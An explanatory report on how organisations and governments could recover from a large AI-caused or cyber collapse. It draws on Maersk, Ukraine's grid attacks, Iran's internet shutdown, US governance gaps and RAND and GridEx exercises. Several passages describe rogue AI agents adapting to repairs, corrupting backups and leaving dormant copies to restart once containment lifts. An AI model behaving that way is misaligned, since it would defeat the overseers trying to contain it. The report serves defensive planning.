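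Suppose instead that an attack hits 2,000 organisations, each with 50,000 machines, and that only 20,000 outside technicians are available. If the organisations share them equally, each gets ten. If each technician rebuilds 25 machines a day, every organisation takes 200 days to finish.

It would be better to send 200 technicians to each of 100 organisations, finish in ten days, and move on to the next 100. The last group would still wait 200 days, but the average wait would fall to 105 days. Power companies, telephone networks and hospitals could go first, because others need them for their own repairs. Someone would have to decide the order, and large companies might try to pay more to be served sooner.

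Organisations can also do more of the work themselves. If each trained 100 ordinary employees to set up ten machines a day, they could finish in 50 days without outside technicians. Maersk showed that this works for laptops, but it doesn't work for repairing a login directory, so a country with plenty of people to install software might still have to wait for a few hundred directory specialists.

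A wider collapse would also remove other kinds of help. Maersk relied on a jet, working airports and three other companies' networks, and its staff organised the repair over WhatsApp on their own phones. If the mobile network had also failed, they would have needed another way to communicate.

### What would be different after an AI-caused event?

**Backups might be subtly wrong.** Ransomware criminals make the damage obvious because they want payment. An attacker who wants lasting harm could change a few medical doses or bank balances at a time for months, so that false records accumulated in the backups. AI could help by inventing plausible changes. If one record in 1,000 is wrong, checking 3,000 at random against paper or another independent source gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰). Staff would still have to find the other altered records.

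The attacker might respond to the repair. Criminals already do this to some extent. Kott and Linkov point to TrickBot, a network of hijacked computers used for ransomware, which recovered quickly after defenders tried to dismantle it. AI agents could watch a rebuild around the clock, notice when staff reconnected a server and try a different way in. A second infection of the directory could add another nine days if staff restored it at the speed Maersk did. Staff would have to build the new network separately and keep their plans off any system that the attacker might be reading.

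**Software might be hard to trust.** A digital signature shows that someone with a particular secret key signed a file and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't help if an attacker stole the key or altered the program before the company signed it. In 2020, Russian hackers altered a program made by SolarWinds, an American software firm, before it was signed, and about 18,000 customers installed the altered version. The NotPetya malware also spread through updates to a legitimate Ukrainian accounting program. If an AI had broken into several software companies, technicians might need installation files from before the earliest suspected break-in. Those files would lack recent security fixes, so before connecting anything to the internet, technicians would have to apply the fixes they could verify.

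**Recovery staff might lose their AI tools.** Technicians who normally ask an AI to write their scripts and explain error messages will work more slowly without one. If an AI model caused the disaster, they may not want to give another copy of it administrator access. An organisation could store a downloadable model from a different developer on an isolated computer with its own power supply. It would be less capable than the best online models, but it would work without the internet.

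AI could make some repairs much faster. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes how one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude moved Bun, a widely used programming tool of about 535,000 lines of code, into the programming language Rust in 11 days. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), from the newsletter Engineer's Codex, reports that GitHub used AI to rebuild the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work, with help from a team, and estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

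This could help an organisation that has lost an old in-house program or no longer trusts it. But in both projects, the engineers had a working original to check the new version against, as well as reliable computers and a working AI service. GitHub's project took about as long as Maersk's entire recovery. An AI can rewrite a payroll program, but it can't work out what each employee earned last month without the records.

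Agents may be more useful in the long, repetitive stage that slowed the HSE, when staff had to restore and test hundreds of applications. If half the work on each server is configuration and testing, and an agent does that half ten times faster, the total time falls by only 45 percent, because people still do the other half at the old speed. The gain might be larger where recovery is limited by a shortage of specialists, because agents could work on many servers at once. Agents would be safest working on isolated copies first, with a person approving any change to the login directory.

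### Which preparations matter most?

Nobody has tested these measures against each other, so any ranking must rely on what organisations lacked in past disasters. On that basis, offline backups come first. Powell says in Riviera's *Maersk’s chief information security officer shares how the company changed* that "there is no such thing as online backup any more", because attackers go after any copy they can reach. Besides ordinary data, the offline copies should include the login directory, the index of backups and the list of systems. An organisation also needs copies of different ages, perhaps one a month for a year, in case an intruder has been in its systems for a long time.

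Rehearsing restoration is also important, because an untested backup may not work or may take far too long to restore. A tape drive that reads 400 megabytes a second would need 25 days to restore the 858 terabytes on G-Drive. Ten drives would need two and a half days, but an organisation that hasn't rehearsed might not discover until after an attack that it has only one. PwC recommends checking that all systems can return to the same point in time. If a shop restores Monday's stock records and Wednesday's sales, the two won't match.

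Stored installation media come next. They matter more when the internet is down or nobody knows which downloads to trust than after an ordinary attack, when most companies could download clean software again. The store should include drivers, licence keys and enough USB sticks to install the software.

Paper contact lists solve a smaller problem, but they cost almost nothing, so every organisation should print them now. They should include home numbers, suppliers' numbers and a meeting place in case the phones don't work.

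Mutual aid, in which organisations agree to lend each other staff and equipment, ranks last for large companies because their partners may be in trouble at the same time. It should rank higher for a small water utility whose only IT technician could be ill or stranded on the day of the attack. These agreements are more likely to work if some partners are in other regions and use different software.

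## How can people be kept alive until systems return?

Restarting a grid can take days, and rebuilding an organisation's computers can take months. Most people can survive only about three days without water, and someone on a home ventilator may have a few hours of battery. Until systems return, people need fallbacks, which are simpler ways of providing essential services with little electricity and no data network. Examples include water tankers, paper prescriptions and battery radios.

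Much of the best evidence comes from Ukraine, where Russia has attacked the power grid since 2022. *Racing against the next winter* (2026), by the Polish research institute OSW, counts nearly 6,000 attacks on the energy system by early 2026. Over the winter of 2025–26, the hardest of the war, attacks damaged or destroyed about 9,000 MW of generating capacity, more than half of what Ukraine had before. Temperatures fell below -20°C, and at times people had electricity for only a couple of hours a day, according to UN Ukraine's *Attacks against Ukraine's energy infrastructure*. Ukraine's banks, government and much of its internet kept working, so its experience is a better guide to living without power than without networks.

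### Water

The most useful fallback for a city's water supply is a generator at the pumping station, because it lets people keep using the pipes. Tankers are a poor substitute. Aid agencies usually plan for at least 15 litres per person per day for drinking, cooking and washing. At that rate, a 10,000-litre tanker load supplies about 670 people for a day, and a city of one million needs 1,500 loads a day. Drinking water alone, at 3 litres per person, would still take 300 loads a day.

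Grinishina (2026) reports in *Иллюзия энергостойкости* ("The illusion of energy resilience") that the Ukrainian government promised Kyiv's water utility ten more generators in November 2026. The government had already called for 20 percent more backup power for services such as heat and water, and for at least two weeks of stored fuel. Grinishina warns that a generator doesn't guarantee water after the next strike, because someone has to connect, refuel and repair it, and it doesn't power the pumps inside tall buildings.

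Public water points can supply a city for a long time. Mykolaiv, a port in southern Ukraine, lost its fresh water in April 2022 when fighting destroyed the pipeline, and residents filled bottles at distribution points for years afterwards. But Mykolaiv had trucks, fuel and purification equipment from elsewhere.

### Medical care

Hospitals fall back on generators, bottled oxygen and paper notes. The aid group People in Need planned to give Ukrainian intensive care units batteries as well (*We are scaling up our efforts to help people survive*). A battery supplies power until a generator starts, or during the hours when it fails.

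Patients at home are harder to protect because someone has to know who they are. In Ukraine, people who have difficulty moving can call the emergency number, 112, and officials arrange regular visits, according to Euromaidan Press' *PM Svyrydenko says Ukraine's energy system faced toughest week since 2022 blackout*. If the phones fail, a clinic could keep a printed list of patients who use ventilators or oxygen machines and send staff to their homes.

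Some of the best evidence for treating people early comes from Hurricane Sandy in 2012, when many American dialysis clinics treated patients before the storm arrived. Researchers compared nearly 14,000 patients in the affected area and found that those treated early had 28 percent lower odds of dying within 30 days. Healthier patients may have found it easier to come in early, so the treatment may not explain the whole difference. Clinics also had warning of the storm, which they would not have before a cyberattack.

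### Heat and cooling

Most Ukrainian city homes get heat from a central plant that pipes hot water to whole districts. Several times last winter, multi-day outages left about 6,000 of Kyiv's 11,000 apartment blocks cold, affecting around two million people. Crews had to drain the water from many buildings, and OSW reports that old pipes often burst when hot water returned.

In Ukraine, the main public fallback is the "Invincibility Point", which UN Ukraine describes as a heated tent or a room in a school or library where people can warm up, charge a phone and get basic help. In one week of January 2026, more than 10,600 of them served over 130,000 people, or about 12 people per point. The total was a small fraction of the number who had lost heat in Kyiv alone, so most people must have stayed at home or gone somewhere else.

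Many people could not have reached a tent. Older and disabled people were often stuck in high-rise flats without a working lift, and a Red Cross volunteer said some flats were as cold as 5°C. Volunteers therefore carried food to people who couldn't leave home, according to Babel's *Five weeks of continuous support*.

JURIST's *Russia attacks on Ukraine energy grid cause severe harm, Amnesty Intentional says* (2026) describes residents heating bricks on gas stoves and warming indoor tents with candles while hypothermia deaths rose. In *'Normal life has disappeared'* (2026), a Kyiv resident told ABC News that people had died of carbon monoxide poisoning, including a family that ran a generator on its balcony. Carbon monoxide alarms and warm sleeping bags would be cheap to hand out before winter.

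Cities can also keep portable boilers ready, which can heat a hospital or a block of flats after the central plant fails. DW reported that Denys Shmyhal, shortly before he became Ukraine's energy minister, praised Kharkiv for having portable boilers and generators ready. He was not a neutral judge, because the government he served in was criticising the city of Kyiv's preparations at the time.

As a last resort, people can leave the affected area. On 9 January 2026, Kyiv's mayor urged residents to leave if they could, and he later said that 600,000 had done so that month. Kyiv Independent's *Over half a million left Kyiv in January amid Russia's energy blitz* (2026) traces the figure to mobile phone billing data. The city's military administration would not confirm it and argued that the power shortage would have been milder if so many people had gone. The data might also have counted people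 as gone when their phone batteries were flat.

In a heatwave, an air-conditioned public room with its own generator serves the same purpose as a heated tent in the cold. Nursing homes need cooling on site because moving frail residents is dangerous. After deaths during Hurricane Irma, Florida required nursing homes to have enough backup power to keep residents cool for four days.

### Food and medicines

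A field kitchen can feed people who have no way to cook, and it needs only fuel, water and ingredients. The Ukrainian Red Cross supported 40 of them last winter as part of an effort that helped more than 250,000 people in five weeks. Shops can stay open with a generator, a paper price list and a cash box. This works better if staff have practised.

Kitchens and shops still need deliveries. Doluda (2026) reports in *'Kyiv is not ready for this'* that by November 2026, Russia was also hitting warehouses and supermarket distribution centres, and that some foods had disappeared from Kyiv's shelves.

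The simplest fallback for medicines is a spare supply at home. Many American states let pharmacists refill some prescriptions in an emergency without contacting a doctor, and a labelled bottle can serve as the record if the computers are down. Insulin typically keeps for about four weeks at room temperature, so losing refrigeration is less urgent than many people fear. These measures help patients get by for weeks, but they can't replace a lost factory or supplier.

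### Money and information

Cash is the obvious fallback for payments, but few people in the Nordic countries use it. Swedish authorities advise households to keep enough cash for at least a week, in different denominations. In 2024, Norway strengthened customers' right to pay in cash, which matters because people can only use their cash if shops accept it.

The Nordic countries are also preparing cards that work offline. The shop's terminal checks the card's chip and PIN, stores the payment, and sends it to the bank when the connection returns. Sweden's central bank set a target of making this possible by 1 July 2026 for essential goods such as food, medicine and fuel. Denmark and Norway have similar arrangements.

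An offline card terminal can't check whether the customer has enough money, so someone has to accept the risk that payments will fail. If people made 10 million offline purchases of €40 each and 1 percent of the payments failed, the loss would be €4 million on €400 million of sales, which a government could cover. The terminals still need electricity, though, and no Nordic country has relied on offline cards nationwide for a week.

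A battery or wind-up radio is the best way to receive news without the internet, because one transmitter with a generator can reach a whole region. Officials can use broadcasts to tell people where to find water and whether to boil it. People can't call for help on these radios, so Ukraine has also worked with mobile companies to keep phone masts powered. If radio and phones both fail, officials can post notices at schools and shelters, as long as residents know in advance to look there.

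### Rationing and repair in Ukraine

When there isn't enough electricity for everyone, Ukrainian operators divide customers into groups and publish a timetable of when each group will lose power. Suppose demand is 18,000 MW and supply is 12,000 MW. If everyone shares the shortage equally, each group is off for eight hours a day. If hospitals, waterworks and other protected customers use 4,000 MW without interruption, that leaves 8,000 MW to meet the other 14,000 MW of demand, and everyone else is off for more than ten hours a day.

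A timetable of power cuts lets people plan when to cook, wash and charge batteries, but Kyiv's has become less reliable. *A 20-kilogram scooter on the 12th floor* (Harasym, 2026) reports an open survey that 170 Kyiv residents answered in November. Two-thirds had gone more than 12 hours without power at least once in the past week, and 57 percent said the cuts didn't match the timetable. People with the worst outages may have been the most likely to answer. But DTEK, Ukraine's largest private energy company, gives a plausible explanation for the mismatch: operators suspend the timetable in an emergency, and damage to local lines can leave a building without power after its scheduled cut ends.

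Repair in Ukraine has depended on many workers and plenty of spare parts. In January 2026, almost 58,000 people were working on grids, power plants and heating networks, according to Ukrinform's *Almost 58,000 people work in repair teams at energy facilities*. By early March, the country had partly restored 3,500 MW of the lost capacity, added about 900 MW of small local generation, and raised its import capacity by 750 MW, according to the Ministry of Energy of Ukraine (2026). Together, these equal a little over half of the capacity the attacks had damaged. Warehouses had also sent energy companies more than 3,300 tonnes of equipment.

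The Red Cross delivered 560 generators with a total capacity of 9.16 MW, about a thousandth of the lost generating capacity. They averaged 16 kW each, enough for a few pumps or part of a clinic.

In February 2026, Ukraine imported about 250,000 tonnes more fuel than a year earlier, an increase of almost 50 percent. OSW thinks generators were the main reason fuel imports rose that winter. If large, efficient generators had burned all the extra fuel, they would have produced about 1.1 million megawatt-hours, close to the 1.26 million megawatt-hours of electricity that Ukraine imported that month. The generators' actual output must have been lower, because small generators burn more fuel for the same output and some of the fuel was used for other things.

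Ukraine imports nearly all its petrol and diesel, and its neighbours supplied about a fifth of its electricity last winter. If an AI-caused collapse hit Poland, Hungary and Romania as well as Ukraine, Ukraine could lose its electricity imports, fuel deliveries and donated equipment at once.

Repair is also dangerous while attacks continue. Euromaidan Press reported that at least 160 energy workers have died since Russia's invasion of Ukraine began, and that Russia has sometimes struck a site again after crews arrived. In November 2026, some repairs around Kyiv were taking four days, and only a third of Ukraine's transformers had shields against strikes (Mukhina, 2026, *Russia cuts power to more than 203,000 families around Kyiv*). On 2 December, Kyiv's heat and water were working normally, but electricity was still short and heating points were open in five districts (UNN, 2026).

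### Power without the internet in Iran

For much of 2026, most Iranians had electricity but no access to the global internet. The government cut it off in January during mass protests, and again on 28 February when the United States and Israel attacked. During the second shutdown, which lasted 88 days, access was about 1 percent of its pre-war level, according to the monitoring group NetBlocks (quoted in SBS, 2026). Iranians could still use a slow, censored national network.

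A member of Iran's Chamber of Commerce said the country's internet shutdown cost an estimated $30 million to $40 million a day directly, and perhaps twice as much in indirect losses, according to Associated Press' *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026). Iran's economy produces roughly $1 billion a day, so the total would be about a tenth of output. GovAI estimates that an American blackout would cost more than half of output. The methods differ, but losing the global internet while keeping electricity and a domestic network seems far less costly than losing power.

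Card payments in Iran fell but did not stop during the internet shutdown, because they could run over domestic lines. Shafaq News' *Iran internet shutdown drives 7.86% drop in transactions* (2026) reports 12.66 billion electronic payments over the winter, against an expected 13.4 billion. The internet was down for 41 days. If all the missing payments fell on those days, Iranians still made almost 90 percent of the payments expected during the shutdown. The war and high inflation probably caused some of the drop.

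Businesses that sold through Instagram had a much harder time. Associated Press' *Iran's monthslong internet shutdown is crushing businesses in an already battered economy* (2026) describes a fashion designer who had made no sales for months and a former employee of an internet provider who now sold hats by a metro stop. Some people moved to Iranian apps, which users found slow and buggy. The government gave officials, and later some professions, SIM cards that could reach the global internet. DW reported that satellite television was one of the few sources of foreign news many households still had.

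By mid-March, the disruption had spread to the domestic network, affecting government websites and banks, according to Filterwatch's *Is Iran Bracing for a Repeat of January?* (2026). Some banking problems continued into June, and the government published no technical explanation, according to Filterwatch's *Network monitoring June 2026* (2026). Iran had spent years building a network that could run in isolation. A country that had not done so, or whose domestic networks were attacked, would probably lose its card payments too.

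Reconnecting Iran to the internet did not immediately restore normal use. The day after access began to return, connectivity was at 86 percent of its earlier level, but traffic was at only about 40 percent. Some customers and sellers had not returned, and many sites remained blocked.

### Do blackouts cause riots?

In *Lights Out*, Johansmeyer (2025) reviewed past cases and found little support for the common expectation that a long blackout will lead to looting and violence. He counted only 22 cases of unrest set off by disasters worldwide since 1970, although older studies counted 176 and 225. People in New York stayed mostly calm in the blackouts of 1965 and 2003. In 2021, Hurricane Ida left more than a million Louisiana households without power, many of them for over a week in extreme heat, and no civil unrest followed.

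The New York blackout of July 1977 is the famous exception. It lasted about 25 hours, and looters damaged around 1,600 shops. Johansmeyer cites an estimate that the unrest caused up to 80 percent of the economic damage. The city was in a financial crisis with high unemployment, and he thinks existing grievances explain riots better than the size or length of a blackout does.

His evidence is strongest for short blackouts in rich countries. He chose the cases himself and counts only overtly political violence, which may leave out people who break into shops because they are hungry. He says he knows of no comparable riot after a blackout since 1977, but during Venezuela's blackout in March 2019, looters hit hundreds of businesses in Maracaibo. Venezuelans were already short of food and had lost their means of paying for it. Puerto Rico went without power for much longer in 2017 and had no large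 riots, but it was receiving aid.

Governments should therefore expect most people to cooperate at first, and plan for neighbours and volunteers to help. They should worry more about unrest if food, water or money runs out, so delivering these early may do more to keep order than adding police.

### How much should households store?

In March 2025, the European Commission urged people to prepare to look after themselves for at least 72 hours. Sweden and Norway recommend a week. A household of four needs about 36 litres of drinking water for three days, along with food that doesn't need cooking, medicines, a torch, a battery radio and some cash.

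A household with 72 hours of supplies would have had enough for the Iberian blackout. But Britain's restoration standard allows five days to reconnect the last customers, so the household could be two days short even if restoration went to plan. Its supplies would still help other people, because officials can spend the first days delivering water to those who have none.

Many people are not prepared for a power cut. *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents* reports a telephone survey of 887 New Yorkers in 2014, two years after Hurricane Sandy. In the survey, 58 percent had a three-day supply of drinking water and food and a working torch. The figure was 70 percent for households where someone depended on electric medical equipment.

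Poorer people may have no spare money or storage space, so advice alone won't be enough for everyone. The timing of purchases matters too. One mother in Kyiv told Doluda that she had bought double or triple her usual supplies when she saw shelves emptying. If thousands of families do this at once, they make the shortage worse. Buying a few extra tins a week in an ordinary year doesn't cause this problem.

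### What if industry stopped for months or years?

If industry stopped working, generators and household stocks would only delay the crisis. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) notes that the world stores only a few months of food, which would probably run out before industry recovered. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a nonprofit, studies how people could survive such a loss of industry.

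The plan starts with communication. Shortwave radio signals bounce off the upper atmosphere and can travel thousands of kilometres without cables or satellites. Radio operators with backup power would find out how far the outage extended, tell people there was a plan, and start measures agreed in advance. Few homes have a shortwave receiver, so local stations or messengers would have to pass the news on.

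Farmers would also have to grow food without factory-made fertiliser or pesticides. They would plant more beans, peas and peanuts, which add nitrogen to the soil, and spread ash from burned landfill wood to supply other nutrients. The researchers assume a pre-industrial yield of about 1.3 dry tonnes per hectare a year and conclude that this could feed everyone. A rough calculation supports their conclusion, but with little to spare. At that yield, the world's 1.5 billion or so hectares of cropland would provide roughly 2,600 calories per person per day. People need about 2,100 on average, and seed, spoilage and working animals would use up much of the difference.

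To produce more food, the researchers suggest clearing more land and growing high-calorie crops such as potatoes and yams. Workers could kill trees by removing a ring of bark from each, then burn them once dry, which is easier than felling a forest with hand saws. But the new fields would provide no food until their first harvest.

Food would also have to reach people. The researchers propose using animals to pull vehicles, fitting ships with sails, and moving some city residents to the countryside, where they would need less transport and could help with the harvest. A skilled worker with a scythe cuts perhaps 0.4 hectares of wheat a day, while a large combine harvester can cut about 40, so replacing one combine would take around 100 people for the cutting alone.

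Some petrol engines could run on wood gas, a mixture of carbon monoxide and hydrogen made by burning wood with too little air. The gas has to be filtered first. It is poisonous, and engines produce less power on it than on petrol.

The researchers acknowledge that many of their proposals are "theoretical only" and need experiments. Most of the individual techniques have been used before, but nobody has combined them to support a modern country.

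| Proposal | What people have done | What remains on paper |
|---|---|---|
| **Shortwave radio** | Amateur operators relayed messages from Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria | A worldwide emergency network with protected equipment and agreed plans |
| **Low-input farming** | Cuban farmers coped with a severe loss of fuel and fertiliser in the 1990s | Feeding the whole world this way, with ash from landfill wood |
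| **Relocation** | Britain moved about 1.5 million people out of its cities in September 1939, mostly by train | Moving and housing far more people without fuel |
| **Animal transport** | Horses and oxen did most farm haulage before tractors, and still do in some places | Finding and training enough animals quickly |
| **Wood gas** | Hundreds of thousands of European vehicles used it in the Second World War | Converting modern vehicles without working factories |
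| **Wind-powered ships** | Sailing ships carried most sea trade until the nineteenth century | Fitting sails to large modern cargo ships in a crisis |
| **Food from leaves** | Small producers have extracted edible protein from leaves | Feeding millions of people without industrial equipment |

Cuba is the closest test of the farming proposals. When the Soviet Union collapsed, Cuba lost most of its imported fuel and fertiliser, and farmers replaced many tractors with oxen. The country avoided mass famine, but adults lost about five kilograms on average. But Cuba kept some electricity and imported food, neither of which would be possible if the whole world lost its industry.

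Draft animals would be especially slow to replace machines. The United States had about 25 million horses and mules around 1920 and has fewer than 7 million horses now, many of them untrained for farm work. A mare carries a foal for 11 months, and the foal needs about three more years before it can do heavy work. Wood gas could spread faster if mechanics had printed plans and suitable older engines, so planners should test it on tractors before relying on a much larger herd.

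## Who would run the recovery, and have the plans been tested?

In the United States, nobody is in overall charge of restoring power, communications, and computing after a collapse. Private companies own most of the infrastructure and would do most of the repairs. The federal government would look for the attacker, offer technical help, and support people who had lost services, but it can give orders to only some of the owners.

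### Who decides what in the United States?

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| How to restart the grid, and in what order | Grid operators, supervised by regional reliability coordinators |
| Whether to force a utility to act | The Secretary of Energy, once the president has declared a grid security emergency |
| How to repair a cloud service or phone network | The company that owns it |
| How to investigate and stop the attacker | The FBI leads |
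| What technical help the victims get | CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency |
| Where to send water, generators and beds | Cities and states, with federal help if a governor asks for it |

Electricity is unusual because the government can give utilities orders. Under a 2015 law, the Secretary of Energy can require them to take particular emergency steps for up to 15 days at a time. The Defense Production Act also lets the government put its own purchases ahead of a manufacturer's other orders, which could help it get transformers sooner.

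The National Cyber Incident Response Plan of 2016 describes how federal agencies would work together. CISA released a draft update in December 2024 and took comments until February 2025. Matthews reports in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack* that the update was still a draft in November 2026. The plan in force is therefore ten years old, and even the draft predates the AI agents that began carrying out multi-stage attacks during 2025.

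The draft includes a scale for rating how serious an incident is:

- **Level 0 (white):** unconfirmed or insignificant.
- **Level 1 (green):** unlikely to have wider consequences.
- **Level 2 (yellow):** could have wider consequences.
- **Level 3 (orange):** likely to have a measurable effect on areas such as national security, public safety or the economy.
- **Level 4 (red):** likely to have significant consequences.
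- **Level 5 (black):** an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, the stability of the government or American lives.

The scale rates consequences, so officials can use it without knowing whether a person or an AI is responsible. It works less well for many small attacks. Most of the water utilities that attackers hit in July 2026 had a local problem, which might rate a 1 or 2. Together, the attacks arguably deserved a 3, but somebody had to notice that they were connected.

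For a major incident, agencies form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group. They did this after the SolarWinds break-in of 2020 and again in 2021, when hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's email servers. Both times, the officials had electricity and working phones, so neither case showed how the group would manage in a collapse.

### Which powers are missing?

In CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, Andrew Faulhaber points to two gaps in the government's control over a recovery. CISA is the national coordinator but has no clear authority to direct other federal agencies. Private companies don't have to cooperate with the government except under a few regulations, contracts and emergency powers.

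Faulhaber wants a lead agency with more authority, which could be CISA. He also proposes an operations centre where CISA, the Energy Department, the FBI, the military, intelligence agencies and local governments could work in the same room when digital communications fail. He would rather win companies' cooperation beforehand with funding, free information about threats and joint exercises than seek broad new powers over them.

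The operations centre seems worth building, because it would be cheap and let agencies talk to each other without a network. But the repairs would happen in thousands of other places, so the centre would also need its own links to grid control rooms and telephone companies. Somebody would also have to set priorities. Suppose a region can deliver 20 tanker loads of diesel a day, and its hospitals, waterworks and telephone exchanges each need ten. A different federal agency looks after each sector and would presumably argue for its own. The president could settle one dispute like this, but not hundreds a day, so the agencies would need to agree in advance which sectors to supply first.

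More authority would also be of limited use to an agency without enough people. CISA lost about a third of its staff in the first year of the Trump administration (Smalley, 2026, *CISA head says agency must change quickly*). In June 2026 the government promised to fill about 600 jobs there, and by September about 250 recruits were waiting for security clearances. CISA had roughly 3,400 employees at the start of 2025, so 600 hires would replace a little over half of those it lost.

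On 2 November 2026, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, sent the agency's leaders a memo on their goals for fiscal year 2027. *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action* (Geller, 2026) reports that the agency will concentrate on understanding risky interdependencies, disrupting major threats and reducing systemic weaknesses. The memo also lists what senior officials need to know about the country's preparedness and CISA's ability to respond (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats*).

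These are sensible things to find out, but an internal memo can't give CISA authority over anyone else. The National Infrastructure Advisory Council recommended much the same goal in 2018. The Energy Department now uses AI to model how critical systems depend on each other, according to Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026).

### How Finland and Sweden do it

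Finland and Sweden settle more of these questions before a crisis. Finland's National Emergency Supply Agency gets most of its funding from a levy on energy. Companies in important industries belong to groups called pools, where they plan for disruptions with each other and with officials. The agency and the companies rehearse serious cyber disruptions in the TIETO exercises. Finland also aims to keep about five months' worth of imported fuel in the country.

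Sweden relies more on legal duties. The national grid operator, Svenska kraftnät, can order power companies to prepare for a crisis, and compensates them for the cost. When the government declares a heightened state of alert, it can require any resident aged 16 to 70 to help. A county governor coordinates civil defence in each of six regions, so someone can set priorities locally if Stockholm cannot be reached.

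The American government could copy the Swedish arrangement for power companies fairly easily, because an owner who is paid for a spare generator has less reason to resist buying one. The Finnish pools might be harder to copy, because Finland has fewer than six million people and the managers of its main utilities can know each other personally. Both countries also designed their systems mainly for war and interrupted trade. Five months of fuel would keep generators running but wouldn't help anyone rebuild a login directory. Neither country has had to recover from a national collapse of its networks.

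### What happened in RAND's exercise

RAND's 2025 exercise about rogue AI agents had four sessions, each of which lasted about two hours and required no preparation. The 50 participants were 17 current or former government officials and 33 analysts from RAND and other organisations. One group included only officials.

The players had trouble working out who was responsible, so they looked for steps that would make sense whatever the answer. Smith and colleagues report that these included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

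The players also wanted to disconnect the most vulnerable infrastructure before the agents reached it, but didn't know which infrastructure that was. They fell back on the government's official list of critical sectors, which is far too broad to identify individual facilities, such as pumping stations, to disconnect. All four groups wanted backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care, in case the existing ones were beyond repair.

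Every group recommended responses that required close coordination with companies and foreign governments. Only one group is recorded as pointing out that the AI would probably have compromised the telephone networks they needed to coordinate. Two groups discussed what to ask of the public and couldn't agree. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would smash equipment needed for the recovery.

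Senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France had similar trouble in a milder scenario, in which criminals use a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three sessions with 15 to 20 officials each. The officials spent time debating whether they were in a national crisis because they had no agreed threshold for one. They also had no baseline assessment of which systems were most exposed, so they couldn't decide what to protect first.

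### What grid exercises keep finding

GridEx, North America's largest grid security exercise, takes place every two years. More than 370 organisations joined the eighth in November 2025, 48 percent more than in 2023, according to the American Public Power Association. Even if all of them had been American utilities, they would make up only about 11 percent of the country's 3,300, though large utilities serve far more people than small ones.

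For two days, the participants responded to a coordinated cyber and physical attack by a hostile state, and on the third, executives and officials held a separate discussion. In one scenario, drones attacked a switchyard at a nuclear plant and a transformer station. Utilities can use equipment to detect drones but generally can't touch one until it has landed, because federal rules treat it like any other aircraft, Utility Dive reported. Participants also found that agencies' guidance on drones varied, so a utility with the right equipment might still hesitate to use it.

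The exercises have revealed communication problems three times in a row. In 2021, participants found that strained communications could "essentially halt the grid restoration process" (HSToday). In 2023, they worried that a single fault could cut the data links between control centres, and recommended looking for alternatives (American Public Power Association). After the 2025 exercise, NERC again recommended better communication in a large emergency, this time between the coordinators who oversee regional grids and the council that represents the industry to the government (ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says*).

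Preparedness may still have improved between exercises, since the organisers can make each scenario harder than the last. But telephones also failed in the Iberian blackout of 2025, so the weakness the exercises found is real. The next GridEx is in 2027.

Between exercises, standards require many utilities to test their cyber response plans at least every 15 months, according to Graham's *GridEx VIII*. Another standard sets the limit at 36 months. Small utilities can now use GridEx-in-a-Box, a ready-made version of the exercise with two short scenarios, one cyber and one physical.

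### What can an exercise show?

Discussion exercises are good for revealing confusion. If two agencies each think the other will call the telephone companies, they can find out in an afternoon and fix it the same week. Participants can also discover that a plan relies on something unavailable in the scenario.

A tabletop exercise is weak evidence that a plan would work. The organisers decide what breaks and when, and a player who says "we switch to the backup" usually gets a working backup. Nobody has gone two nights without sleep or is worrying about their family. A trial with real equipment, such as the Plum Island restarts, can show whether a generator starts, but it covers only the few machines the organisers bring.

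Passing a few exercises is also weak evidence that a plan is reliable. A plan that fails one time in five would pass four independent tests in a row 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴). Exercises also cannot show how likely an AI-caused collapse is, because the organisers assume one. RAND deliberately emphasised loss of control, so the players' alarm about it is better evidence of how unprepared they felt than of the size of the risk.

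### Do the plans fit an AI cause?

**Unclear attribution** needn't delay the first repairs. A crew can restart a generator without knowing who attacked it, and the American plan already separates helping the victims from pursuing the attacker. Deciding when to reconnect systems is harder. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends removing the threat before lifting the measures that contain it, because a hostile AI might leave dormant copies of itself on other devices and start again once people relax their restrictions.

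An accident calls for the opposite approach. If AI agents from several companies are only reacting badly to each other, breaking the connection between them may end the problem. Gruetzemacher suggests automatic circuit breakers that people can reset quickly, like the rules that pause trading on a stock market. But officials may not know on the first day whether they are facing an accident or an attack. Resetting the breakers too soon would help a hostile AI, while treating an accident as an attack could keep a country offline for weeks longer than necessary.

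They could avoid some of this dilemma by restoring services in ways that are safe in either case. For example, a city could run its water pumps by hand on local generators, with no network connection, while investigators checked the data centres. The FBI and CISA might still disagree about when it was safe to reconnect the rest, and CISA can't overrule the FBI.

If **several sectors failed at once**, no one would be responsible for setting priorities among them. The failures would also strain arrangements for outside help, because each sector normally expects the others to be working.

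**Untrustworthy communications** may be the easiest of these problems to prepare for. CISA already coordinates SHARES, a network of shortwave radio stations that can carry messages when ordinary networks fail. But radio doesn't prove who is speaking, and AI can imitate voices. Control rooms could keep sealed sheets of one-time code words so that operators can check that a spoken order to open a breaker is genuine. In September 2026, CISA, the FBI and foreign agencies issued guidance on communicating during outages (Edwards (2026), in *CISA, Partners Issue Guidance on Outage Communications*). It is for service providers, so it doesn't settle how governments would talk to each other.

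### Which gaps have closed since 2025?

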